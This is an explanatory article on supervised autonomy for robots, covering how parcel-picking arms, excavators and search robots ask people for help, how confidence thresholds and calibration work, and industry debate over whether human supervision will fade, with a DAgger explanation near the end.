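# Supervised autonomy for robots in warehouses, construction and disaster response

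## What supervised autonomy means and how a robot asks for help

In supervised autonomy, a robot carries out a task by itself while a person sets its goals, handles exceptions and can intervene. It suits work that varies too much for a fixed program, such as handling parcels, digging foundations or searching rubble. In the simplest example, parcel handling, a robot arm takes boxes, padded mailers and plastic bags from a pile and puts them one at a time on a conveyor, at more than 25 a minute. Every so often the vision software cannot make out a parcel to pick, and the arm stops. A worker, possibly in another country, sees a picture of the pile on a screen and clicks on the parcel to take. The arm then carries on. Automation Distribution's *Parcel Induction* describes this set-up, which runs on software from the Texas company Plus One Robotics. The worker usually needs about six seconds, according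 to Robotics 24/7's *How Supervised Autonomy Keeps Robot Arms Moving* (April 2024).

The worker clicks to choose the next parcel, and the robot moves its arm by itself. Plus One Robotics (2026) still described its product as supervised autonomy in April 2026, after two billion picks.

### How it differs from other arrangements

Supervised autonomy differs from related forms of robot control in who perceives the surroundings, who decides what to do, who produces the movement, and who can stop the machine.

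| Arrangement | Who perceives | Who decides | Who moves the machine | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The person, through the robot's sensors | The person | The person, directly and continuously | The person |
| Shared control | Both | Both, during the same movement | Both: the system combines their commands | Both |
| Remote assistance | The robot; the person sees what it sends | The person answers one question, the robot settles the rest | The robot | The robot; the adviser may have no stop button |
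| Supervised autonomy | The robot; the person watches or looks when called | The person sets goals and handles exceptions, the robot settles the rest | The robot | Both |
| Full independence | The robot | The robot, within the goals it was given | The robot | The robot; nobody is on watch |

Remote assistance often takes place within supervised autonomy. The parcel worker, for example, is a supervisor who gives remote assistance for six seconds at a time. A remote adviser who answers a robot's questions but cannot influence its goals or stop it is giving remote assistance without supervising.

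There are also cases in between. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ground robots on rough terrain, describes safeguarded teleoperation, in which a person drives but the robot checks each command and blocks dangerous ones. The robot does not infer the driver's intention or propose another route. Under shared control, the robot also contributes to the motion. For example, the driver might indicate a direction while the robot adjusts its steering and speed to the ground.

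Sources use these terms differently. Feng and colleagues class supervised autonomy as the highest level of teleoperation. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) counts high-level human direction as a form of shared control. Erik Nieves, chief executive of Plus One, told Robotics & Automation News (2025) that people were "controlling the robots remotely" when they dealt with exceptions, although clicking on a picture is remote assistance by the definitions above. The answers to the four questions are a more reliable guide than a product's label.

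### Origins, and why one level is not enough

The idea of supervised autonomy predates the term. In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was studying undersea work that was too deep for divers and too varied for fixed automation. He proposed supervisory control, in which a computer runs short, well-defined parts of the job while a person monitors it from a distance, occasionally gives it new instructions and takes over when necessary. Brooks and Sheridan describe an experimental arm called SUPERMAN in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine did the rest. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and started a stored program. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn, pulled and measured the resistance. Strong resistance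 meant that the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, took a new grip and turned again.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ten levels of automation. At level one the person does everything. At the next few levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level five it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. At level seven it acts and then reports. Above that it tells the person less and less, until at level ten it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter a popular belief that automation was all or nothing. They never intended the scale as a guide to design, although critics faulted it for not offering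 design guidance.

*Supervised Autonomy* (Cheng and Zelinsky, 2001) uses the phrase as the name of a framework with five parts. The robot avoided collisions without instructions, the operator saw the same video as the robot, commands took everyday forms such as "Go Between", the robot kept a plain record of events, and a simple touch screen combined these functions. In the demonstration, a small wheeled robot travelled from one room to another on seven instructions, and neither the robot nor the operator had prior knowledge of the building. If the robot lost sight of its landmark, it stopped and notified the operator. It could also suggest landmarks, because the operator, with far better eyesight, might choose one that the tracking software could not follow. The paper reports one successful journey and no measured comparison with other methods, so it shows only that the arrangement was workable.

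A robot can be at several levels of Sheridan and Verplank's scale at once. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each of these can have its own level. In an experiment reported in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 participants supervised Spot, a four-legged robot, as it explored an outdoor site. Spot walked and avoided obstacles by itself. It also chose its own route, but a participant could redirect it by placing a waypoint on a map. When it detected an object, a participant had to accept or reject the label. Walking was therefore near the top of the scale, route-finding was in the middle, and object recognition was at the level where a person approves each result.

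Grasping adds another function. Contreras and colleagues found that researchers studying mobile robots with arms still vary the autonomy of the base or the arm separately, and neglect the problem of handling both together. Stopping is also a separate function, so an excavator that often needs help with digging may still stop by itself when somebody walks in front of it.

### The help loop

A request for help follows much the same steps on very different machines.

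1. The software estimates its confidence. On the parcel arm, a program called PickOne takes an image of the pile, finds each item the gripper could take and gives each a confidence score. Plus One Robotics' *PickOne Brochure* puts the typical response time at 250 to 480 milliseconds.

2. It compares the score with a confidence threshold, the level of estimated certainty below which the robot stops and asks a person. If at least one parcel clears the threshold, the arm picks it and no person hears about it. Simpler systems watch for symptoms instead. One version of the Spot experiment raised an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds, or had covered no new ground for ten.

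3. The robot reaches a safe state. For an arm above a pile of parcels, standing still is enough. A machine with a load in the air may have to lower it first, and one on a slope may have to back off, so its designers need to choose a safe state for each stage of the job.

4. It sends images and a question. A narrow question saves time. In Plus One Robotics' *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a remote worker hears a beep, sees a picture of a blue tote and clicks "Empty", which sends the robot on to the next tote.

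5. The person answers. The answer may be a click on a parcel or a waypoint on a map. Both count as interventions, a term that covers any human action that changes what a working robot does, up to a full takeover.

6. The robot acts on the answer. PickOne passes the position of the chosen parcel to the robot's controller, and the arm makes the pick.

7. It checks the result. A second camera looks at the place where the parcel should now lie and shows whether the arm has put it down at the right angle, or has picked up two at once. In one version of the system, two parcels together make the conveyor run backwards into a reject bin, and an employee sorts them out by hand. The check matters after a human answer as well, since the person may have clicked on the wrong thing.

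8. It logs the event. Plus One stores the answers and uses a selection of them to train later versions of the software. Cheng and Zelinsky's robot kept a log that could also replay a journey from the same starting point.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold lets mistakes through and a high one wastes people's time. Suppose an arm attempts 1,000 picks, of which 50 would go wrong without help. The figures below are invented and assume the person always answers correctly.

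| Confidence threshold | Calls for help | Calls that prevent a mistake | Needless calls | Undetected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| 80% | 60 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 95% | 200 | 38 | 162 | 12 |
| 99% | 500 | 46 | 454 | 4 |

Each rise in the threshold prevents fewer mistakes per needless call than the one before. Going from 50% to 80% prevents 15 more mistakes but adds 30 needless calls, or two per mistake prevented. Going from 95% to 99% adds more than 36 needless calls per mistake prevented. The calls also take time. At 25 picks a minute, a robot makes 1,000 picks in 40 minutes, but a person needs 50 minutes to answer 500 six-second calls. That rules out any useful fan-out (the number of robots one person can keep working at once).

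The right confidence threshold depends on the cost of a call for help, *c*, and the cost of an undetected mistake, *E*. A robot that acts at confidence *p* faces an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*E*, so asking costs less when (1 − *p*)*E* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*E*. If a missorted parcel costs as much as 20 calls, the threshold should be 95%. If a mistake costs as much as 10,000 calls, it should be 99.99%, and a robot in difficult surroundings would then ask about almost everything. If the helper is right with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile only if *p* < *q* − *c*/*E*, so a less reliable helper justifies a lower threshold.

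Jiang and colleagues built a system and trained it on 134 simulated missions to recognise when the robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a human instruction was likely to help. Each participant then supervised the real Spot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its object labels.

With fixed rules, the robot raised an average of 17.0 alerts per session, compared with 10.7 with the learned system. The share of alerts that led to an intervention followed by measurable progress rose from 47% to 63%, and the area explored rose from 596 to 678 square metres. The robot also recovered slightly faster after the learned alerts, but that difference was not statistically significant. Participants reported the heaviest workload when there were no alerts, which suggests that removing alerts does not make supervision easier. The study had few participants, most of them inexperienced,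 and tested only one exploration task.

### Robots that are confidently wrong

This way of asking for help depends on the robot's confidence score falling when it is about to fail. A robot that is wrong but confident scores above its threshold and acts without asking. The last four mistakes in the invented table are of this kind, and only a robot that asked every time would be sure to avoid them.

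This difficulty also affects vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025) describe *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* as the first study of calibration in such models. Calibration is the match between confidence and results, so a well-calibrated robot succeeds in nine out of ten attempts that it rates at 90%. They found a mismatch and proposed two corrections, one of which combines the model's confidence across several wordings of the same instruction.

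Godwin (2026) points out in *CalVLA* that a robot can keep issuing confident commands after its gripper has missed the object. Godwin tested whether OpenVLA, an openly available model, was less confident in runs that would end in failure. The unmodified model scored 0.45 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking of failures and successes and 0.5 is chance. Further training on its own successes and failures raised the score to 0.73, but the average number of completed tasks fell from 58 to 55 out of 100. Godwin tested only one model on one simulated set of tasks, and did not test whether a person could use the improved confidence signal to rescue a run.

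A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to show when a robot needs help. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) included a dummy predictor that gave every run the same score, the average success rate. It scored best on a common measure of calibration but was no better than chance at separating failures from successes. A robot that used a threshold on this score would ask for help on every run or on none. The paper's own method measures how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage of the task. It reached 0.88 on the ranking measure, which tests how well scores separate failures from successes.

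They then let low confidence trigger a short handover to an expert program, which stood in for a human helper. In simulation, success rose from 88.7% to 94.7% with help in 10% of runs, but reached only 92.0% with help in 30%, so more help did not reliably raise success. The method used complete recordings to choose which runs to help. A robot in the middle of a task does not have a complete recording, so a live system might well gain less.

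*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses a different method, conformal prediction, for robots that plan with a language model. The method uses past cases to decide how many possible actions to keep on a list, so that the list contains a correct action as often as the designer requires. The robot acts if one option remains and asks for help if there are several. The statistical guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the past ones, which is not true in many workplaces.

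### What makes a workplace unstructured

An unstructured workplace is one where the layout, objects or people change in ways nobody can fully specify in advance. Warehouses can be unstructured even when they look orderly. Nieves gives crushed boxes and oddly shaped parcels as examples of unexpected things that machines do not naturally adapt to. He adds that most warehouses are existing buildings with old equipment and tight layouts. A familiar product can also arrive in new promotional packaging. Building sites and collapsed buildings are harder, each for different reasons.

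| | Warehouse | Building site | Collapsed building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of objects | Many shapes and wrappings, within known limits of size and weight | Soil, materials and partly finished structures that change from day to day | Rubble, dust, water and damaged contents, often with no usable plan |
| People nearby | Staff whom barriers can keep away from the arm | Workers on foot and drivers of other machines | Rescuers, and survivors whose positions may be unknown |
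| Communications | Usually a fixed, dependable network | Usually wireless, with gaps and interference | Weak or intermittent links, long delays |
| Typical cost of an error | A damaged or missorted parcel, a short stoppage | Injury, a cut pipe or cable, expensive rework | Harm to a survivor, further collapse, loss of the robot |

Conditions are almost ideal for the parcel arm to ask for help, because it can stop safely at any moment, its network is good, and most of its mistakes do little harm. Parts of the same loop carry over to heavier work. Contreras and colleagues review several systems, including a large excavator for contaminated ground that plans its own digging and can ask an operator for help when success looks unlikely. On an ordinary building site, however, an error could cause anything from a badly shaped trench to a death, so one threshold for the whole machine would make little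 sense.

In a collapsed building, a robot's request for help may not get through. Contreras and colleagues suggest that a robot could run on its onboard systems when delays are long and return to manual control when the link is good. This keeps the robot working, but it also leaves it without human control when the surroundings may be least like anything in its training. Designers must decide beforehand whether the robot waits, backs out or goes on if the link fails halfway through a request.

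## Why some expect warehouse robots to need people permanently

Erik Nieves, chief executive of Plus One Robotics, thinks warehouse robots will always need help from people. He told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that he and his co-founders built the company on the premise that AI, however good it became, "would not be good enough". The "one" in the company's name refers to the person added to the machine. A warehouse is nevertheless a likely place for robots to stop needing help, although asking for it is easier there than on a building site or in a collapsed building.

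Nieves reached this view after more than 25 years at Yaskawa, a maker of industrial robots. Yaskawa asked him to find customers outside the car industry, and he told Logistics Matters (2024) that every trade he looked at was more variable than manufacturing. A production-line robot can reach for each part in the same place, but a parcel robot has to locate every parcel. In Plus One Robotics' *The Missing Middle*, he places his product between two established businesses, car welding and robotic surgery. On a car line, a few people maintain 200 welding robots that can do only what they were programmed to do, while in surgery one surgeon operates one very flexible robot. Nieves wants one person to be responsible for many flexible robots.

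### What Plus One reports

When Plus One Robotics' robots call for help, remote workers known as crew chiefs respond. The company's *Robots Work. People Rule* lists new or unusual items, items stuck together and damaged items as likely reasons for a call, and Nieves adds partly hidden items. He told Robotics 24/7 that the usual six seconds per intervention would not get much shorter, so the company can assign each crew chief more robots only by reducing the number of calls. In an account published by the company, one crew chief reports controlling 20 or more robots at once.

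Nieves described the same division of labour to Robotics & Automation News in October 2025, and presented it as a way to absorb surges in volume without hiring temporary staff. Two months later, in *The AI winter is coming and retailers need a plan*, Nieves (2025) forecast a short slump in AI investment for 2026, but expected robotics foundation models, which learn from robots' daily work, to become more important. But Sereact, a German competitor that makes software for picking robots, raised $110 million in April 2026, according to MassRobotics' *Cortex 2*.

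Plus One Robotics announced in the same month that its second billion picks had taken two years, compared with eight for the first. Shaun Edwards, the chief technology officer, said the data validated the founders' belief that people would amplify robots. But the announcement gives no intervention rate, and the number of picks is not enough to tell whether crew chiefs are becoming less necessary. Robotics 24/7's *Plus One Robotics reaches 1 billion picks across robot fleet* had earlier reported pick accuracy of more than 99%, but that figure is for robots and crew chiefs working together, not for robots alone.

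### Nieves's argument

The argument starts from packaging, which never stops changing, so there will always be items a robot's vision model was not trained on. Nieves imagines a warehouse that trains its vision system on every product in the building and then runs without people. He expects a new package, or an old product in a promotional wrapper, to arrive within about two days. Such changes were expensive for older systems, which needed product images, grip instructions or manual tests for each unfamiliar item and again whenever a retailer changed the packaging, according to PYMNTS's *AI Solves the SKU Problem That Stalled Warehouse Automation* (2026).

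Having a crew chief handle a case costs little compared with having an engineer remove the underlying problem. Suppose, for illustration, that both cost $36 an hour. A six-second answer from the crew chief then costs six cents, and a 40-hour week of engineering costs as much as 24,000 answers. If a problem came up once a day, it would have to continue for more than 65 years before a week spent removing it paid off. The argument for relying on people is weaker if one improvement to a model removes thousands of different problems at once.

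Nieves also thinks that robots should not learn from every intervention. His example is a box that bursts and spills its contents. A robot might put each item on the output conveyor, which would look like a success at the picking station, but the loose items would cause trouble in the sorting equipment further along, which is built for parcels. Plus One therefore selects which interventions go into its training data. The example is a good reason to have someone decide which solutions are acceptable, but a weaker reason to have someone watch every shift, because engineers could make that decision once and program the robot to stop whenever a box bursts.

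Plus One has already done something similar for cases where the arm picks up two parcels at once. If both enter the sorting loop together, a scanner may miss one label and the second parcel may travel to the first one's destination. Grippers with individually controlled suction cups make this less common but cannot prevent it. In one solution, the arm takes back one of the parcels, holds it until the other has cleared the area and puts it down again. Plus One developed the other solution, the reject bin, for the parcel carrier DHL, and it lets the arm keep picking at full speed. Neither solution requires a crew chief, but the bin requires an employee. Physical mishaps like these are better evidence of a lasting need for people in the building than of one for people at screens.

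### Contact, touch and missing data

Nieves's argument is based on the variety of things in a warehouse. Another obstacle, according to two robotics researchers, is that robots have little data about physical contact. When a gripper closes on a plastic bag, the bag changes shape, and the grip depends on friction from surface details too small for a camera to detect. Items underneath others are even harder to handle. A person can reach into a bag, recognise an object by feel and pull it out, but a robot that relies on cameras cannot.

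In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Ken Goldberg explains why simulation has not solved this. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines. Simulated training works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but handling objects depends on small deformations and changing friction, which are very hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

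Goldberg's "100,000-year data gap" comes from comparing the data available to train language models and robots. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video paired with the commands that moved their motors. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year's worth, which many people had gathered in under a year by teleoperating robots. If people collected one year of data each year, matching the language models would take 100,000 years. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers cannot yet extract precise three-dimensional hand movements from it.

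The result depends on a constant rate of collection. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or 5.5 years of data per year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would still take about 18,000 years. But if the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years in a little over 14 years. Parcel sorting is also much less varied than the internet, so a year of sorting data may do little to train a general-purpose robot.

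Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually, but gives no date. He predicts neither a permanent need for people nor a wait of 100,000 years. For the next few years, he recommends combining machine learning with conventional engineering on particular tasks, so that working robots collect the missing data. This is also what his company sells. He was still making the data-gap argument in January 2026, in the interview *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

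The gap concerns robots that can do almost anything, and a parcel arm needs far less, so Ambi's experience is more relevant to Nieves's claim. Goldberg calls Ambi's machines fully autonomous but says they drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators then help. Ambi's totals work out at roughly 520 parcels per hour of robot data, so three drops an hour would be about one parcel in 170. At that rate, even with 22 years of data on one task, the machines would still need people about 24 times in an eight-hour shift.

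### Brooks on dexterity

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot who now builds wheeled warehouse robots at Robust.AI, doubts that more data of the present kind would be enough. He argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that in machine learning's successes with speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers first put the data into a form that suited the task. Speech systems, for example, divide sound into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Engineers have no comparable history of work on touch, and no established way to record, store, transmit and replay it.

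Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks mainly criticises Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoid robots largely on video of people at work. Such video doesn't record what people feel with their hands.

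The videos show how much one person relied on touch after a lifetime of using it, but they don't rule out that a machine trained without touch could find another method. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay and suggested other sensors, such as infrared and ultrasound. Brooks replied that he did not object to those solutions and was arguing only that ordinary cameras would not be enough, which is a much narrower claim than the essay's title suggests. He also admits that language models surprised him and most other researchers by doing so well without any experience of the physical world.

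He predicts that the first profitable deployment of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, after September 2035. He expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids within 15 years, but he thinks many will have wheels, simple grippers or suction cups. Scientific American contrasts his forecast with that of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, who in March 2025 called the problem "a few-years-away".

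Brooks's forecast is starting to be tested. Figure's humanoids sorted parcels for 200 hours without remote control in May 2026. In November, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik announced a plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). If those robots handle goods at a profit by 2030, Brooks will have been wrong by at least five years.

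Brooks's argument matters less for robots without fingers. He points out that soft shipping packages and suction grippers have developed together, and that suction is now the easiest and fastest way to pick up such packages. This slightly weakens Nieves's argument, because some packaging changes make a robot's work easier.

### How often a robot has to ask

If new items and packaging keep arriving, robots will always need some help, but their calls could become too rare to need dedicated staff. The rate of calls depends on the share of picks that involve something new and the share of new things that the robot can't handle. If one pick in 100 involves a new item and the robot fails on half of those items, it calls for help once in 200 picks. If it fails on only one new item in 500, it calls once in 50,000 picks, even though the packaging is changing just as fast.

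Models that can handle unfamiliar items reduce the second share. MS Direct, a Swiss company that stores and ships goods for online shops, keeps more than 60,000 different products in its Arbon warehouse. The first picking robot it tested did not recognise many of them. MassRobotics' *MS Direct and Sereact automate night shift picking with AI* describes the replacement, a Sereact robot that examines each object and chooses a grip without training on that product. It handles about 1,500 single-item orders a day, works at night and paid for itself in about nine months. Sereact's two-armed robots have since started sorting clothing returns for Zalando, as Popa (2026) reports in *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe*.

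This directly counters the claim that the software will keep failing on new products, but only for part of the work. The robot serves one of the warehouse's nine picking stations, and employees still do the more complex picks. Its 1,500 orders are under 2% of the items MS Direct handles on an average day across all its sites.

Sereact reports one request for remote help in about 53,000 picks across its whole fleet, according to MassRobotics. Körber's *AI robotic picking systems*, an undated page from a company that sells Sereact's technology, gives one human intervention in every 300 to 400 picks, more than 130 times as many. The page may be older than Sereact's figure, or Körber may also be counting help from staff on site. Whether anyone has to keep watch depends on which rate applies. The table applies both rates, and a higher one for comparison, to 20 arms that each make 25 picks a minute,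 assuming each request takes six seconds to answer.

| One call per | Picking time between calls, per arm | Calls per hour from 20 arms | Answering time per hour | Working time lost if each answer took ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 picks | 2 minutes | 600 | 60 minutes | 83% |
| 350 picks | 14 minutes | 86 | 9 minutes | 42% |
| 53,000 picks | 35 hours | fewer than 1 | 3 seconds | 0.5% |

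If a robot calls for help once in 350 picks, answering takes little of a person's time, but someone has to be ready to answer at once. If it calls once in 53,000 picks, a supervisor with other work could respond ten minutes later and the delay would hardly matter. Nieves could therefore be right that a robot will always need someone to call, even if the crew chief's job disappears. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks names the human intervention rate as the key metric for self-driving cars, and it is just as important for warehouse robots.

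The cost of each call for help also matters. Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, said that the economics often collapse if a robot needs a person even once an hour, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*. One six-cent click an hour would add little to a business's costs, so his warning makes most sense where somebody has to walk to the machine. Nieves's claim that people are cheap holds for problems that a click can solve, but not for problems such as a burst box, which someone has to deal with in person.

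Nomagic's results give some support to both sides. The company roughly halved the interventions its robots needed by aiming a new model at the situations in which they most often got stuck. Wulfmeier also describes a very long tail of rare situations, each of which accounts for fewer interventions, so further reductions may be harder. The new model does not reach 99.9% success alone, and Nomagic relies on older software to catch its errors.

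Some warehouses already run for short periods without staff. Brightpick, another robot maker, told Robotics & Automation News in November 2025 that its robots could pick orders unattended overnight and store them for packing the next morning. Nomagic's Swiss customer Brack.Alltron runs autonomous shifts through nights and Sundays. A Sunday with the nights on either side lasts about a day and a half, which is within the two days that Nieves allowed. A harder test would be a week without staff while new stock kept arriving.

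## Why others expect supervision to fade, as on excavation sites

Nieves expects robots to always need people. Others expect a person to supervise a robot at a new task only until it can manage with less help. Excavation is the best example so far. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company that fits excavators with sensors and a computer, still had people supervising its machines in November 2025. Since August 2026, some of its excavators have been digging with nobody in the cab.

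### From supervised digging to empty cabs

Former engineers from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, founded Bedrock in 2024. Oitzman (2025) recounts in *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* that their first excavator was running four or five months after the first simulations, and that they were testing on a real site by that November. Bedrock trained a model on large amounts of data to copy skilled operators, rather than writing rules for digging. Boris Sofman, the chief executive, compares the model to a language model that produces a path for the machine's body instead of words.

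The largest supervised trial took place on a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, with the contractor Sundt Construction. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* describes a rack on the excavator's cab roof with laser scanners, satellite positioning, motion sensors and eight cameras, all feeding a computer in the cab. Excavators of 20 to 80 tons loaded trucks whose human drivers followed their usual routine.

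By November 2025 the excavators had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock. Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all, and its project manager, Dan Green, said Bedrock accounted for about 10% of machine use on the site, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. Green also said several very experienced operators, each with a different way of digging, were teaching the system.

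Bedrock was then aiming for full autonomy in 2026, and in August it announced that excavators with empty cabs were working on three projects. Oitzman (2026) lists them in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, a Texas site with several million cubic yards to move, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard job with Zachry Construction. The excavators clear ground, cut and fill, and make rough cuts ahead of more detailed work. This is better evidence than a one-off demonstration because Bedrock had set its target publicly and met it nine months after announcing the Phoenix results.

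### What people still do

A site manager still sets the plan, and the excavator works out its own movements. Sofman told Construction Dive that it operates only in approved conditions and stops if it detects a fault. He described night work as still to come. According to Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*, the excavator also stops if a person or an unauthorised object gets too close, waits until the area is clear, and then restarts on its own.

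If the excavator stops making progress, it will "call home", says Kevin Peterson, the chief technology officer. Crews still organise access, truck movements and neighbouring jobs, and mechanics maintain the machines, as Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out.

This is still supervised autonomy, but the supervisor's job has changed. During the year of testing, people watched the excavators. Now the operator's seat is empty, and a person at a remote post responds when an excavator signals for help. Software, rather than a person, checks whether the work is advancing, much as the simpler alerts on the four-legged robot Spot did.

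An excavator can also dig steadily in the wrong place without calling for help, because it is still making progress by its own measure. The site manager or a surveyor would then have to catch the mistake.

Bedrock has also become more ambitious about working near people on foot. In 2025 Sofman told ENR that geofencing, a virtual boundary around the machines, protected workers by keeping them away. The company now says its excavators need no barriers and can work among other equipment, such as the water trucks that Peterson says drive up to the excavator and force it to react. Without a boundary that everyone respects, a machine has to detect every person who approaches.

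### Results since August

Bedrock Robotics has been paid for the work since mid-August. Dina (2026) reports in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* that it raised $600 million in October at a valuation of $4.1 billion, up from $1.75 billion in February. It has more than doubled its customer count since 2025 and signed contracts in states including Minnesota, Florida and Virginia. Sofman wants at least 100 machines in commercial operation by 2027, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Heavy equipment retrofits set to outpace custom hardware*.

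Bedrock was not ready to retrofit customers' excavators at the launch. It sells its system as a kit that it can fit to a contractor's own machine in a day, but in August it was deploying only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters. Peterson expected the system to be running on customers' equipment by the end of the year.

The evidence on reliability is thin. A spokesperson said in September that remote intervention was rare and that the machines were approaching human productivity, according to The Rundown's *Bedrock's autonomous excavators target construction's operator shortage*. The same article says that Bedrock had not established how much earth the machines had moved on the three projects, and that nobody outside the company had confirmed either claim. "Rare" could mean once a shift or once a month, which would require very different numbers of staff. Neither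 Dina nor Move the Needle mentions an accident in their October articles, but that is weak evidence of safety without a count of operating hours and near misses.

The funding shows that investors are confident, but part of it will pay for field teams to keep the machines running, which suggests that the machines will still need human labour. O'Shei argues that Sofman's target is achievable only if the machines can cope with mud and constant vibration without an autonomy engineer on site for every shift. If each excavator no longer needs an operator but takes up half of a technician's time, the saving is much smaller than the operator's full wage.

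### How corrections can make themselves rarer

One general reason to expect robots to need less help over time is that they can learn from each correction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the standard method, DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation".

1. An expert does the task while a computer records each situation and what the expert did in it.
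2. Engineers train a model to imitate the expert.
3. The model does the task itself and gets into situations of its own making. For each one, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
4. The engineers add these corrections to the earlier examples and retrain the model on the whole collection.
5. They repeat the third and fourth steps many times and keep the version that performs best in a separate test.

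The third step matters most because experts rarely get into trouble, so recordings of their work contain few examples of getting out of it. Ross and colleagues showed this with a computer racing game in which a kart could fall off the track. Training on more laps by a human expert did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds, each adding one lap of data. In a second game, a model trained on expert play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the model had no example of what to do when it was too close.

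The original DAgger method is awkward on a real machine because a person can't easily name the right action at every instant while the robot is in control, and people don't want to let a poorly trained excavator carry out its mistakes. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the person watches and decides when to take over. They steer the robot back to a good position and return control to it, and their actions during the takeover become training data. Interventions that a supervisor would have made anyway therefore provide examples that may make later interventions unnecessary.

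### What the mathematics promises

Suppose a task takes *T* actions and the trained model chooses wrongly with probability *e* at each one. Each action can cost at most 1, so the total cost is at most *T*. For plain imitation, Ross and colleagues give an upper limit on the extra cost, compared with the expert, of

*T*² × *e*.

There are *T* chances to make a first mistake, each with probability *e*. A mistake can put the robot in a situation the expert's examples never covered, where it may go on making mistakes for the rest of the task, up to *T* more. Multiplying *T*, *e* and *T* gives the formula. With *T* = 100 and *e* = 0.001, the limit is 10 mistakes in 100 actions, even though the model is right 99.9% of the time in situations the expert would meet. This is a worst case, but not an unrealistic one, since an example that the paper cites gives about 4.7 mistakes with the same numbers.

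With corrections, the limit becomes

*u* × *T* × *e*,

plus a constant that further rounds of training can reduce. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the limit is 0.1 mistakes, a hundred times lower than before. The advantage also grows with the length of the task. Making the task ten times as long multiplies the first limit by 100 and the second by only ten.

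The result depends on several assumptions, and some fit digging better than others. One is that the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. An operator can follow a shallow scoop with a deeper one, so *u* is small for such mistakes. But if the bucket cuts a gas pipe, the operator can't undo the damage. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the limit is no better than for plain imitation.

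The formula for plain imitation also measures *e* in the expert's situations, while the formula for corrections measures it in situations the robot gets itself into. Those may be stranger and harder to learn, so an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to reach with corrections. The model must be able to learn good responses to all of these situations at once.

Training must also continue for enough rounds. For *T* = 100 and *u* = 1, that means on the order of 100 rounds with unlimited data in each, and many more if each round contains only a few runs. Finally, the proof relies on strong convexity, a mathematical property that the training of large neural networks lacks. The theory explains why corrections should help, but it cannot be used to predict how often an excavator will get stuck.

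### Results from robots trained on their own mistakes

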